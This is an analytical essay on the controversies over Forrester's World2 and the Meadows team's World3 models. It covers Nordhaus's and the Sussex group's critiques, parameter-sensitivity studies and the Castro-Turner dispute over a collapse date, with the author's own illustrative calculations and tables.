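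Writing assumptions down is useful, but it does not make them accurate. Common sense can establish that very heavy pollution kills people, but not whether it doubles the death rate or multiplies it by nine. Bardi compares Forrester to Newton, who proposed a law of gravity he found plausible and then checked it against the measured orbits of the planets. Forrester had no observations of a world in collapse to check his model against, so the comparison favours Nordhaus. Bardi himself quotes John Sterman, a leading system dynamicist, who considered it "sloppy and lazy" to ignore numerical data or statistical tools when they are appropriate.

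Some of the disagreement was about what counts as good science. *The World Model Controversy* (Myrtveit, 2005) traces the two sides to system dynamics and econometrics, and describes the dispute as one over facts, theories, principles and values. Nordhaus preferred models of one or two equations, fitted to data for a single country, because he believed nobody could understand how a model with 43 nonlinear relations behaved. Forrester thought such small models left out the interactions that cause the problems.

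### Production and technology in World2

Nordhaus wrote that World2 implied "dramatic returns to scale": twice as many blast furnaces and twice as many ore fields would produce four times as much pig iron. Bardi answers that Nordhaus had looked at one equation in isolation and never showed that the whole model behaved this way. The equations allow a more definite answer. Leaving constants aside, total material output in World2 is

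$$\text{output} = \text{capital} \times (1 - \text{share in agriculture}) \times e$$

where $e$ is a table function of the fraction of the original resources that remains. It is 1 when all of them remain and 0.5 when half do.

If capital doubles and the remaining fraction goes from a half to one, output does quadruple. But raising the fraction amounts to refilling a half-empty mine with ore that is easier to extract. A world that started with twice as many ore fields would have the same *fraction* left, so doubling its capital as well would only double output. If this is the equation Nordhaus meant, he treated a fraction as a quantity, and the charge fails. A different objection does apply, because the equation omits labour. Twice as many machines therefore produce twice as much even with no additional workers, whereas economists normally expect each extra machine to add less.

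Nordhaus's complaint about technology is more serious. He cited the economists John Kendrick and Edward Denison, whose studies found that output per unit of input had risen 1.5 to 3 percent a year for a century. Over the 130 years of Forrester's projection, growth at those rates would multiply output per unit of input by a factor of 7 to 47. Nobody knows whether the growth will continue that long, but setting it to zero, as Forrester's model does, is a very strong assumption.

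Forrester replied that World2 does contain technology, as part of capital. *World Dynamics* states on page 53 that capital includes education and the results of scientific research. He told Oltmans that he had combined knowledge and machines because they behave alike. Knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, as machines help to produce machines, and it also decays, since each generation has to learn it again.

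Treating technology as capital works for technology that lets people produce more of the same things in the same way, but not for technology that saves resources or reduces pollution. In World2, tripling capital per person multiplies pollution per person by 5.4, and resource use rises with the material standard of living that the capital supports. A research programme that led to cleaner furnaces would therefore enter the model as additional capital and make pollution worse. Nordhaus's criticism still holds in a modified form, because Forrester included technology but gave it the same environmental effects as other capital.

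### Forecasts for 130 years, and Keen's countercharge

Nordhaus accused Forrester of "some lack of humility toward predicting the future" and noted that in World2 the world's material standard of living peaked in 1990. Forrester called all existing computer models of social systems preliminary. Hecox notes that Forrester also acknowledged that World2 made no allowance for changes in people's values once they recognised their predicament. But Forrester said he had more confidence in this model than in any other available to him, and should therefore use it to recommend action.

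A model can be better than the alternatives and still not be good enough to guide policy. In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a critique for the RAND Corporation, Allen (1975) concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated their model's suitability as a policy tool.

Nordhaus later made very long projections of his own. He received the 2018 Nobel memorial prize in economics for his work on climate change, including DICE. *Formulation Experiments with a Simple Climate/Economy Model* (Fiddaman, 1995) called DICE the best-known climate-economy model. In *The appallingly bad neoclassical economics of climate change* (2021), the economist Steve Keen quotes the 1973 paper at length to judge Nordhaus by the standard he set in it. Keen accuses him of "making up numbers to support a pre-existing belief", namely that climate change will do little economic damage.

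Keen's main evidence is a 1991 paper in which Nordhaus divided the United States economy by sensitivity to climate. Nordhaus put 3 percent of national output in highly sensitive sectors, 10 percent in moderately sensitive ones and 87 percent in sectors that warming would hardly affect. The last group included manufacturing, mining, trade, finance and government. Keen objects that Nordhaus assumed warming would hardly affect these sectors without measuring it, reasoning that most of their work happens indoors or, in mining, underground. Later studies kept the assumption for nearly all of these sectors.

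Keen attacks a second method, common among other climate economists, which infers the effect of warming from income differences between warm and cold places today. He reproduces it with data for the American states and finds that output per person falls by 0.318 percent times the square of a state's distance, in degrees Celsius, from the national average temperature. For warming of 2.5 degrees, that formula gives a loss of about 2 percent. But Florida and North Dakota can trade with the rest of an unchanged planet, and comparing them does not show what happens when the temperature of the whole planet changes. Like Forrester's pollution table, the method uses evidence from a narrow range of conditions to draw conclusions about very different ones.

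Other writers have mostly added to this criticism. Asefi-Najafabady, Villegas-Ortiz and Morgan (2020), in *The failure of Integrated Assessment Models as a response to 'climate emergency'*, made points similar to Keen's, and Ursin (2024), in *DICE*, reported that leading economists consider the model fundamentally unreliable. The 2014 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change partly answers the criticism in a passage that Keen quotes. It estimates annual losses of 0.2 to 2 percent of income for additional warming of about 2 degrees, but it also describes the estimates as incomplete and dependent on disputable assumptions, and notes that many omit catastrophic change. Economists in the field had thus disclosed the weakness, although Keen argues that politicians took the numbers more seriously than the warnings.

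If Keen is right, Nordhaus did not meet his own standard. That would not show whether Forrester met it or provide evidence for the tables in World2.

### Which charges apply to World3

Nordhaus's criticism of how Forrester's model links income and population largely fails against World3. He extended it to "the Meadows model", qualified by "I think", before he could inspect the equations. In World3, families already want fewer children as they grow richer, yet the standard run still ends in decline. Hecox quotes a 1971 press report that none of the Meadows team's changes to Forrester's model had made any major difference to the crisis forecasts. If the link between income and population had been as decisive as Nordhaus believed, correcting it should have changed those forecasts substantially.

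The charge about data applies to World3 in a weaker form. The 1974 volume documents the equations and gives reasons for the numbers in them, which *World Dynamics* hardly did. In a 1992 passage that Bardi quotes, Nordhaus acknowledged that the team seemed to have calibrated some equations to data, such as the one for population, although it had estimated none of the behavioural equations econometrically.

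Even a documented table can contain a part that has not been tested. The downturn in the standard run depends on the rising part of the curve for $F$ (the share of capital needed to obtain resources), a part the model had not come near by 1970. Comparing the model with earlier years therefore could not show whether that part was right, too steep or unnecessary. Records from individual mines and oilfields can suggest its shape, but applying that shape to all the world's resources at once is still a judgement.

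Nordhaus's objection to the treatment of technology in World2 applies almost unchanged to the 1972 version of World3, where technology improves only when the modeller changes a number. However, the modeller can clean up industry in World3 without adding capital, which World2's combined variable does not allow.

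## Resources, prices and technology in the Sussex critique

In World3, the stock of nonrenewable resources can only fall, there are no prices to signal scarcity, and technology improves only when the modeller changes a number. These features could be said to decide the outcome in advance, even if every constant in the model is correct. Researchers at the University of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit, who had early access to the equations, made a similar argument in *Models of doom* (Cole, 1973). Hayes considers the book the most carefully argued rebuttal of *The Limits to Growth*.

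### A falling stock without prices

Critics and defenders of World3 disagreed about resources because they differed in how far they trusted technology. According to Hecox, the optimists expected the experience of the previous century to continue, with industry mining ever poorer deposits and finding a substitute for any material that ran out. The pessimists replied that new technology creates problems of its own, such as radiation, waste heat and damaged ecosystems. Page, a contributor to the Sussex book, considered how the models might behave under more optimistic assumptions about resources and technology.

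The arithmetic used earlier for the standard run shows how much such assumptions can matter. It assumed that resource use grew by 4 percent a year, and industrial capital stopped growing around 2020, when 34 percent of the resources remained. Suppose that from 1970 technology also reduces the resources needed per unit of output by a fixed percentage every year. The dates below come from this simplified calculation, not from World3.

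| Yearly fall in resources needed per unit of output | Growth of total resource use per year | Capital stops growing around |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +4% | 2020 |
| 1% | +3% | 2029 |
| 2% | +2% | 2042 |
| 3% | +1% | 2066 |
| 4% | 0 | 2130 |
| 5% | −1% | Never |

Each extra percentage point delays the decline by more than the one before. Somewhere between 4 and 5 percent, the decline disappears, because total use then shrinks fast enough that the remaining stock never falls to the threshold. Doubling the stock, as the 1972 team did, delays the decline by only 17 years.

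Discoveries have a similar effect. If the usable stock grows by 2 percent a year while use grows by 4 percent, capital stops growing in the late 2050s. In his 1973 review, Nordhaus cited productivity growth of 1.5 to 3 percent a year. If resource saving proceeded at the same pace, growth would end between about 2035 and 2066. That is a long delay, but avoiding the decline altogether would also require slower economic growth.

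The 1972 runs included technology only as one-time improvements. If output grows at 4 percent a year, cutting the resources or pollution per unit of output by three quarters keeps the annual flow below its starting level for 35 years, after which it continues to rise. Critics whose work Hecox reviews questioned why pollution could never fall by more than three quarters. World3 omits the feedback they expected, in which dirty air and water provoke local protest, then regulation and better technology, and people demand a cleaner environment as they grow richer.

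Prices would add another response to scarcity. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives buyers a reason to use less, mining companies a reason to explore and inventors a reason to look for substitutes. The price can also rise before extraction becomes difficult if owners expect a shortage and hold back supplies. In World3, nothing signals scarcity until 40 percent of the resources are gone.

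Mihajlo Mesarovic and Eduard Pestel's rival world model, published in 1974 as *Mankind at the Turning Point*, divides the world into ten regions. *Groping in the Dark* (Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann, 1982), a book on the first decade of global modelling, describes an experiment that tested different oil prices in this model. With the price fixed at a low level, the oil suddenly ran out and the developed regions went into a catastrophic decline. With a higher price they adapted gradually, and both the producers and the consumers in the developed world did better. Raising the price above the best level made everyone worse off.

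The experiment supports the critics on resources, since a price that starts rising early enough can turn a collapse into an adjustment. It supports them less on pollution. Nobody owns the atmosphere, so nobody charges for polluting it, and pollution normally gets a price only after a government has noticed the problem and acted on it. The market's corrective loop is therefore much weaker in the double-resources run, where pollution ends growth, than in the standard run.

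Robert Solow, a leading growth theorist at MIT, thought that Forrester's assumptions drove his results. According to eoinaldo's Substack essay *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, the controversy led economists to include exhaustible resources explicitly in their growth models. One result was the advice to invest the income from a mine or oilfield in buildings, machines and tools, so that later generations inherit a different kind of wealth. This works only where capital can replace the resource. In World3, extra capital can be used to mine poorer ore but cannot replace the ore itself.

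### Reruns of the world models

Sam Cole, a mathematical physicist in the Sussex group, evaluated the structure of World2 and World3, and he and the mathematician Robert Curnow tested how the models responded to changes. According to eoinaldo, they found that the results were very sensitive to the parameters and that the models had no adaptive feedback that could prevent a collapse. Splitting the world into developed and developing countries also led to inconsistent results.

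Cole thought the data behind World3 were no better than those behind World2, although World3 has about three times as many equations. In places the modellers had inferred how a society changes over time by comparing different countries in a single year, a method that can miss improvements in technology. Suppose they plotted resource use against income for the countries of 1970. A poor country in that year could buy engines and furnaces that did not exist when the rich countries were equally poor. If technology keeps lowering resource use at each level of income, data from a single year cannot show the decline, and a model built on those data will leave it out.

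The best-known Sussex test ran the model backwards to see whether its equations would reproduce the known past. They produced unrealistic histories, which Cole and Curnow took as a sign that the assumptions were wrong. But a bad backward run is weak evidence against the equations, because running a model backwards can magnify small errors in the starting values. If nature removes half of a pollutant every ten years, an error in the starting amount also halves every ten years in a forward run, but doubles every ten years in a backward run. Over the 70 years from 1970 back to 1900, it grows 128-fold. Even a correct model would therefore give an absurd value for 1900 if the 1970 measurement were slightly wrong.

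Starting the model earlier and running it forwards avoids this problem. According to eoinaldo, a run that began in 1850 instead of 1900 collapsed in 1970, and the writer Kevin Kelly later pointed out that starts in 1600 or 1800 also lead to collapse about a century afterwards. How much these runs prove depends on their starting values. The calendar year does not affect the equations, except where the modeller sets a date for a policy to begin. A run that starts in 1850 with the population, capital and resources of 1900 would therefore only repeat the standard run 50 years earlier, with a turning point around 2020 moved to 1970.

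The test would be informative with real values for 1850. The people of 1850 would have listed fewer usable resources than those of 1970, because they had no use for uranium and little for oil. A modeller who treated their list as a fixed stock would have predicted a shortage, and would have been wrong because people found new uses and techniques. According to eoinaldo, Donella Meadows conceded part of this point, acknowledging that World3 could not represent the passage from the industrial era to the one after it. Her concession limits the model to a single industrial era with a given idea of what counts as a resource, and the critics asked whether that era would last until 2100.

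Other critics supplied the missing loops. Robert Boyd added technology to World2 in a 1972 note in *Science*, which Hecox cites for its discussion of the extreme positions on the world's future. Oerlemans, Tellings and de Vries published "World Dynamics: Social Feedback May Give Hope for the Future" in *Nature* the same year. Hecox cites it as an example of work that replaced some assumptions with equally plausible ones and reached considerably different conclusions.

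The effect of adding a technology variable to World2 depends on how fast that variable grows. In the model, tripling capital per person multiplies pollution per person by 5.4. If technology made production cleaner by 3 percent a year, it would cancel that increase in 57 years; at 1.5 percent a year, it would take 113. Capital per person that grows by 2 percent a year triples in about 55 years. Over that period, technology roughly keeps up with growth at the faster rate, but pollution per person more than doubles at the slower one. Both rates lie within the range that Nordhaus cited for productivity, so a critic and a defender of the model could each choose a plausible rate and get the result they expected.

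### Technology that costs capital and arrives late

The American edition of the Sussex book included a reply from the Meadows team, whose members repeated their case over the following decade. They argued first that World3 contains more technology than the critics acknowledged. *Groping in the Dark* reprints the 1974 technical volume's explanation, which sorts technologies by how widely societies had already adopted them. The ordinary equations include medicine, birth control, higher crop yields, more efficient industry and the mining of poorer ores, all of which spread without delay as long as the economy can pay for them. Recycling, pollution control and solar energy were feasible in 1972 but not yet in general use, so the modeller can switch them on. The team left out inventions that nobody could yet imagine.

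The limits in the standard run are also well above 1970 levels. Farmers can cultivate twice as much land as they did then, and the maximum yield is three times the 1970 average, which together would allow six times as much food if erosion and pollution did not interfere. Donella Meadows wrote that such estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction without changing the general conclusions. The resource calculations partly support her. With ten times the original resources and use still growing by 4 percent a year, capital stops growing around 2078, because a fixed stock cannot sustain a constant growth rate indefinitely. But this only defends the assumed size of the stock, and the Sussex group also objected to the missing feedback.

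Her team replied to the point about feedback that real technology works less smoothly than the critics imagined. By their account, people must first see a problem and then commit money, effort and time to solving it. If basic knowledge is sufficient, they find a solution after some delay, and a further delay follows while they test, accept and adopt it. The solution then has effects of its own, sometimes far from where people applied it. A complete model of technology would include all of these steps.

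Several of the steps require capital, and the growth formula for industrial capital shows why they are harder to take later. While resources are plentiful, society can divert about 12 percent of industrial output from investment to cleaner or more efficient production before capital stops growing. Once extraction takes up 30 percent of capital, society can divert only about 4 percent. The team likewise argued that a society that has already overshot its limits may be unable to pay for conservation.

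They also warned that technology can make an overshoot worse. A technique that hides the first signs of a limit lets growth continue, so the economy is larger when it reaches the limit. In the 1972 runs, each added technology let growth continue until it reached the next limit.

This sequence is persuasive only if societies deal with limits one at a time and too late. If people work on resources, pollution and soils together, and keep improving their methods, removing one limit need not expose another. The 1972 comprehensive-technology run comes close to this, and its decline comes only near the end of the simulation.

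By 2004 the team had added part of the critics' loop to the model by including technology that responds to problems and raises the capital-output ratio. Capital stops growing once the ratio has risen by 55 percent, which takes 44 years at 1 percent a year and 88 years at half a percent. If new technology saves capital as well as resources, the ratio never reaches that level.

The change answers the charge that the model cannot respond at all. The dispute is now about the cost of the response, which the modellers still have to set. They assume it is expensive, which may be right for filters on old factories, because these add equipment without adding output. The assumption is less obviously right for a new process that uses both less material and less machinery.

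### Three assumptions Donella Meadows doubted

In *Groping in the Dark*, Donella Meadows answered a questionnaire for global modellers that included a question about which parts of her model she trusted least. She named three assumptions she considered both dubious and important enough to worry about: that the capital-output ratio is constant, that industry's investment is whatever remains after other uses of output, and that labour has little effect on production.

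The first is central to the disagreement with economists. A constant capital-output ratio, like World2's production equation, rules out the diminishing returns to machinery that economists expect. A common textbook assumption is that output rises with the cube root of capital when the number of workers and the technology stay the same. Doubling capital then raises output by only 26 percent, so the capital-output ratio rises by 59 percent. A rise of 55 percent stops growth in the formula, so capital would level off just before it doubled, even without any shortage of resources.

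In the economists' version, growth continues only if technology improves or the workforce expands. World3 grows without new technology because its machines produce more machines at a constant rate, so it can reach physical limits without slowing first. Adding only diminishing returns to World3 would slow its growth. Adding technological progress as well would restore that growth and provide some of the means to reduce its damage, so correcting only one of these assumptions gives a misleading picture of what correcting both would do.

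Under the second assumption, a food shortage cuts investment while consumption keeps its 43 percent of output. Real societies might cut consumption instead. In the standard run, reducing consumption to 33 percent of output in time to protect investment could keep capital growing for only about two more years at the growth rate used above, until about 29 percent of the resources remained instead of 34 percent. The same cut would help more in a food crisis, where industry declines mainly because investment is lost.

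In World3, labour affects output only when there are too few workers to run the machines. Better health or education does not make workers more productive. The model therefore treats each additional person as someone who needs food and uses resources, and almost never as someone who might find a better way of doing things. Optimists about technology base much of their case on people's ability to find such improvements.

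She also said that the model was probably unreliable once a collapse had begun, because nobody knew enough to represent how society would respond to a complete reversal of historical trends. This concedes much to the Sussex group. Marie Jahoda, in a postscript to their book that Hecox quotes, argued that people change their social arrangements when they find conditions intolerable. A model that cannot represent the response to a severe decline cannot show how far the decline would go, although it might still correctly predict that one would start.

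Donella Meadows said that most of the Sussex tests were "quite meaningless" to her team and had not changed its policy conclusions. But she called them probably the most rigorous testing the model had received, and admitted that they had revealed characteristics her team had not fully understood. She recommended that sponsors give every documented model to its strongest ideological enemies.

### One resource and one pollutant

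World3 combines coal, iron, building stone and diamonds into what Hayes calls abstract "resource units", and uses a single variable for long-lived pollutants. *Global modelling* (1999), a paper on uncertainty in such models, lists excessive aggregation as one reason the early world models never entered the scientific mainstream.

The energy scholar Vaclav Smil illustrated the objection in a 2005 passage quoted in *Limits To Growth*, a University of Leeds teaching page on the model. He noted that liquid oil is relatively limited but can be replaced by other fuels, while phosphate rock has no substitute but exists in immense deposits. He found it "extraordinarily meaningless" to lump the two together, or to combine short-lived atmospheric gases with long-lived radioactive waste.

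Aggregation can overstate or understate scarcity. If an economy depends equally on two materials, with 10 percent of one and 90 percent of the other still in the ground, the average is 50 percent, at which World3's table assigns 10 percent of capital to extraction. If the plentiful material can replace the scarce one, the actual burden may be smaller. If industry needs both, the scarce one matters most, and the same table, read at 10 percent remaining, would assign 90 percent of capital to extracting it. Smil's examples therefore do not show that the standard run is too pessimistic, because nobody can tell without knowing which materials can replace which.

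In the Sussex critique, Marstrand and Sinclair complained that a single global variable for pollution draws attention away from urgent problems that people could still solve, and teaches nothing about how pollution interacts with the rest of the world. Residents can see and smell a polluted river, and they can often identify the factory responsible. A substance that accumulates worldwide for decades gives much less warning. Local pollution is therefore the strongest example of the critics' corrective loop, while persistent global pollution is the strongest example of the delays in World3. Because World3 represents only the second kind, it covers only the conditions in which a response is slowest.

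### The speed and cost of a response

A model with growth and a fixed limit will end in decline if it has no corrective response, but not if the response is free and instant. Applying either result to the world requires evidence of how quickly people respond and what it costs them.

A small calculation shows how much the speed matters. In it, pollution at first grows by 4 percent a year along with the economy. When pollution reaches a level people consider dangerous, they decide to act, but nothing changes for some years. They then cut pollution per unit of output by a fixed percentage every year while the economy keeps growing.

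| Years before cuts begin | Peak, as a multiple of the danger level | Years above the danger level, with cuts of 6% a year | Years above the danger level, with cuts of 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 27 | 16 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 55 | 32 |
| 40 | 4.8 | 109 | 64 |

With cuts of 3 percent a year, pollution never comes back down, because the economy grows faster than its methods improve. The calculation leaves out the damage done in the meantime, which in World3 would lower the limit. Hecox noted in 1976 that the critics had not explained why they ignored the time societies need to recognise a problem. The Meadows team had at least estimated such delays, although the estimates were often guesses.

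Economists have mostly supplied evidence about cost. Nordhaus returned to the subject in a 1992 paper for the Brookings Institution, dismissing the updated model as "Lethal Model 2". In a passage that eoinaldo quotes, he expected greenhouse warming, or the policies to slow it, to cost between 0 and 2 percent of world income by the middle of the twenty-first century. Even a 2 percent loss, spread evenly from 1992 to 2050, would lower annual growth by less than 0.04 percentage points. Martin Weitzman estimated that technological change was perhaps 40 times larger than the adjustment needed for the depletion of exhaustible resources. By that ratio, if technology adds 2 percent a year to income, depletion takes away 0.05 percent a year.

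If these estimates are right, the limits slow growth a little but do not end it. But the estimates describe economies in which substitution was working and damage was still moderate. Keen's criticism of how economists arrived at the climate figures also applies here. Extending the estimates to a world with much scarcer resources or much heavier pollution repeats what Nordhaus accused Forrester of doing, but in the optimistic direction.

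An average cost can also hide how steeply the cost rises with each further cut in pollution, as in the sugar factory example in *The Limits to Growth*. A society might easily afford to halve its pollution but not to cut it by 95 percent with the same technology. The useful evidence would therefore come from industries that have already made cuts as deep as a given model run requires, with records of what they paid and how long the cuts took.

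## Small parameter changes that remove the collapse

The Sussex group wanted to add missing relations to World3, but Vermeulen and De Jongh (1976), in *Parameter sensitivity of the Limits to Growth world model*, changed only its parameters. They reported that when three parameters are changed by 10 percent each in 1975, "the world population collapse predicted by the model is averted". Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros (2019), in *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model*, quote that sentence and describe the experiment behind it. Few of World3's parameters were known to within 10 percent, so the result looks very damaging to the model, though how damaging it is depends on what the three changes do to the simulated economy.

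### One parameter at a time

Vermeulen and De Jongh altered each parameter by a small percentage, reran the model and compared the percentage changes in the main variables. This is a local sensitivity analysis, because it covers only small changes around a single run. The World3 team had also varied parameters by hand, but judged the results by looking at the curves.

Nine of the most sensitive parameters belong to three sectors:

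- In industry, they are the capital-output ratio, the average lifetime of capital and the share of industrial output that people consume.
- In the population sector, they are normal life expectancy, the length of a woman's fertile life and the normal desired family size.
- In agriculture, they are a factor that scales crop yields, the fraction of land harvested and the inherent fertility of the land.

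None of the nine describes resources or pollution, although these end growth in the standard and double-resources runs. This is because the size of a limit matters less in a growing economy than how fast the economy approaches it. By the simplified arithmetic used earlier for the standard run, 10 percent more resources would delay the end of capital growth by about two years. Capital that wears out 10 percent sooner would delay it by about six years, because industry and its use of resources would grow more slowly.

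Vermeulen and De Jongh then changed several parameters together, again by 10 percent each.

| Run | Changes in industry | Changes in births |
|---|---|---|
| A | Higher capital-output ratio, higher consumption share, shorter capital lifetime | None |
| B | Same as A | Shorter fertile life, larger desired families |
| C | Lower capital-output ratio, lower consumption share, longer capital lifetime | None |
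| D | Same as C | Longer fertile life, smaller desired families |

A shorter fertile life raises the number of births in World3, because the model divides the number of children each woman has by her fertile years. Run B therefore combines slower industrial growth with more births, and run D combines faster industrial growth with fewer births. Only runs A and C have exactly three changes. Run A is almost certainly the one that averts the collapse, because it slows industrial growth while run C speeds it up.

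De Jongh published a further sensitivity study of the model in 1978. A year earlier, Austin and Cottler had used the same local method on "the Forrester world model", as they call it in their title. That name would suit World2 better, though Heath and colleagues treat the paper as a study of World3. Austin and Cottler argued that the output of a model this sensitive to its inputs is of "little practical interest". But they also looked for sensitive parameters that people could change in the real world to relieve the problems. Small changes in such parameters have large effects, which makes policies that act on them powerful even though errors in measuring them are dangerous.

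### Why 10 percent has such a large effect

In the earlier example, investment adds 11.1 percent to industrial capital each year and depreciation removes 7.1 percent, which leaves growth of about 3.9 percent.

The changes in run A reduce investment to 8.8 percent of capital and raise depreciation to 7.9 percent. Neither number moves far, but the difference between them shrinks from 3.9 to 0.9 percentage points. The table gives the growth rates from the same formula for each change separately and for all three together, with the shares for agriculture and services held fixed.

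| Parameter changed by 10 percent | Growth if the change slows industry | Growth if the change speeds industry up |
|---|---|---|
| Capital-output ratio | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| Consumption share | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| Lifetime of capital | 3.1% | 4.6% |
| All three | 0.9% | 7.3% |

Compounding magnifies the gap. If nothing else affected growth, industrial capital would multiply over fifty years by 1.6 at the lowest of these rates, by about 7 at the baseline rate and by 34 at the highest.

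The difference in population growth is also small. Suppose, using round figures for illustration, that population growth of 2.1 percent a year around 1970 consisted of births of 3.3 percent minus deaths of 1.2 percent. If the number of children per woman follows desired family size exactly, the two changes in run B raise births by 22 percent and population growth to 2.8 percent. The opposite changes in run D lower growth to 1.5 percent.

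Any model of exponential growth has this sensitivity if it calculates growth from separate gains and losses, so the sensitivity is not evidence of a programming mistake or an odd choice of equations. Similarly, if a bank's income barely exceeds its costs, a small percentage error in either one can double its estimated profit or wipe it out. Projecting growth over a century therefore requires an accurate net rate, which cannot be calculated from rough estimates of the separate parameters.

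### Does run A refute the book or follow its advice?

A defender of World3 could answer that run A nearly stops industrial growth, and *The Limits to Growth* recommended stopping it. Heath and colleagues note that the book's scenarios kept the general shape of the standard run unless the team made specific, drastic changes, such as limiting families to two children and setting investment equal to depreciation. Investment exceeds depreciation by 55 percent in the formula's baseline but by only 11 percent in run A. Three small changes to the inputs thus take the economy most of the way to equal investment and depreciation, which the book counted as a drastic change.

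A calculation with a simplified model, not World3 itself, shows how this affects the timing. The model has only two stocks, industrial capital and nonrenewable resources, and assumes that resource use is proportional to industrial output. It takes the share of capital needed to obtain resources from World3's table. All three cases are identical until 1975.

| Case | Initial growth | Capital peaks around | Peak, as a multiple of 1975 | Capital in 2100, as a multiple of 1975 |
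|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of run C | 7.3% | 2009 | 9.2 | 0.1 |
| Baseline | 3.9% | 2022 | 5.5 | 0.15 |
| Changes of run A | 0.9% | 2054 | 1.9 | 0.7 |

Industry rises and falls in every row. With run A's changes, it peaks about 30 years later and at a far lower level, then declines more slowly. Capital falls to half its peak by about 2045 in the baseline, but not until about 2090 with the slower growth. Because World3 has long delays, much of any effect on population could come after 2100, when the simulation stops. That may be part of why Vermeulen and De Jongh saw no population collapse.

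The 1972 team's own run with stable population and capital but no new technology had a similar result. The defence holds so far, because in this model fast growth leads to a steep fall and slow growth to a gentler one, as the book maintained.

But only run A's higher consumption share resembles the policy the book recommended. The team wanted a stable society to keep depreciation as low as possible by making things that last, but in run A machines wear out sooner and produce less. Births also continue as before. Industry grows by 0.9 percent a year and population by about 2 percent, so industrial output per person at first falls by more than 1 percent a year. The run avoids a collapse by making people gradually poorer, which nobody in the dispute proposed.

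These details dropped out as the finding spread. The Foresight Institute's *acolytes of neo malthusian apocalypticism*, a polemic against renewed interest in the book, claims that the model "had to be finely tuned" because changing three parameters by 10 percent removes the collapse. The model would be finely tuned if most nearby values gave no collapse, but the formula suggests otherwise. Moving each of the three parameters up or down by 10 percent gives eight combinations. One produces the growth rate of run A and another that of run C. The other six leave growth between 2.3 and 5.9 percent a year, fast enough to use up a fixed stock early. Vermeulen and De Jongh found the combination that removes the collapse by identifying the most sensitive parameters and moving them all in the direction that slowed growth. When Heath and colleagues later varied the inputs at random, they also found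 futures without a sudden fall, but in areas of low probability.

The changes begin in 1975, so until then Run A is identical to the standard run and fits the historical record equally well. It therefore describes a world that starts to behave differently in 1975, rather than one whose behaviour the modellers had measured wrongly. If they had misjudged the lifetime of capital by a large amount, industry in the model would have grown too fast or too slowly between 1900 and 1970, and they would have had to adjust another parameter to compensate.

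Such adjustments remove most of the sensitivity. Suppose capital really lasts 10 or 20 years instead of 14, and the modeller changes the investment rate to keep growth at 3.9 percent. By the earlier arithmetic, with resource use growing at 4 percent a year, capital growth still ends between about 2019 and 2021. Once the overall growth rate is right, even large errors in the individual parameters make little difference. This supports the team's belief that rough numbers would be good enough, at least for this sector.

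The protection is only as reliable as the measured growth rate, however, and growth before 1970 is weak evidence of growth afterwards. Meadows and colleagues gave a rate of 7 percent a year for industrial output, which is closer to the rate in run C than to the 3.9 percent of the illustrative baseline. Consumption could easily have risen from 43 to 47 percent of industrial output without anyone regarding the change as historic. The experiment therefore only slightly weakens the conditional claim that sustained fast growth ends in a steep fall in this model. It casts more doubt on the claim that a steep fall was the most probable outcome unless society deliberately changed course, because ordinary drift in a few economic ratios might have slowed growth just as much.

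### Castro and Turner on the date of a collapse

Dennis and Donella Meadows usually declined to date the collapse. Graham Turner, a later supporter who had been comparing World3 with historical data, was less cautious. Turner (2012), then at CSIRO, Australia's national research organisation, wrote in *On the Cusp of Global Collapse?* that the data continued to confirm the standard run. He thought the rising amounts of energy and capital needed to produce oil matched the way the model breaks down, with resource extraction taking capital from the rest of the economy. He wrote that this leads to "global collapse by about 2015" in the modelled scenario.

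Rodrigo Castro, who works on computer simulation at the University of Buenos Aires, answered in the same journal, *GAIA*. His title called arguments for imminent collapse premature when based on simulation models. Turner defended himself there in 2013, and his title described the model as "more than a mathematical exercise". Heath and colleagues cite Turner's reply as confirmation that nobody had yet done an uncertainty analysis of World3. The two men were therefore arguing about the model's precision without knowing its margin of error.

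As a technical reason to distrust World3, Castro (2016), in *General Concepts about Global Modeling*, cites a 1979 review by Hugo Scolnik, who had worked on a rival Latin American world model. Scolnik found that changing five parameters by plus or minus 5 percent drastically alters the behaviour mode. The growth formula makes a strong effect plausible. Changing only the three industrial parameters by 5 percent gives growth of 2.4 to 5.6 percent a year, before any change in births or food. Whether this alters the mode or only its timing depends on how the modes are defined. In the reduced calculation, industry peaks and declines even at 0.9 percent growth, but population may collapse by 2100 in one run and not in another.

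Castro's other objection concerns the way World3 combines influences. Many equations take a normal value, usually that of 1970, and multiply it by one factor for each influence:

$$X = X_{\text{normal}} \times F_1(X_1) \times F_2(X_2) \times \dots \times F_M(X_M)$$

World3 calculates life expectancy, for example, using the product of four multipliers. Castro compares this method to the small-signal approximation in engineering, which replaces a complicated device with a simple equation that holds only near a chosen operating point. Near 1970 every multiplier is close to its normal value, so the way they combine hardly matters. Errors accumulate as conditions move away from those of 1970, and a collapse is about as far from them as the model ever gets. If each of the four multipliers is 10 percent too high, their product is 46 percent too high. The individual curves may also be used outside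 the range where there was reason to trust them.

Dennis Meadows seems to have shared some of this distrust. He told Castro in a 2012 interview that he did not trust World3's output once it started to approach the peak in population. That is a problem for Turner, who warned about the years around the peak in industry and the fall in population that follows. It is equally a problem for critics who cite run A, because they can show that a collapse has been averted only if the model can be trusted to describe one.

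Turner knew that the 1972 team had warned against reading its time scale too precisely, but he argued that the data had stayed so close to the model that the early stages of a collapse could begin within a decade or might already be under way. His argument has some merit, because decades of agreement would establish the overall growth rate, and with that rate fixed, errors in the individual industrial parameters shift the peak by only a year or two. But agreement on growth does not show how much of the resource remains or how quickly extraction becomes expensive, and doubling the initial stock alone would move the date by 17 years. Turner therefore also needed reliable knowledge of the resource stock to give a date as exact as 2015.

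Turner nevertheless kept the date. *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner, 2014) described a sequence in which industrial output per person begins to fall sharply at about 2015, death rates rise from 2020 and population falls after about 2030. Turner also asked whether the economic troubles after the global financial crisis were connected with the model's mechanism. Scientific American's *Apocalypse Soon* reported that he feared an earlier collapse than Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the original study, because of peak oil rather than climate change.

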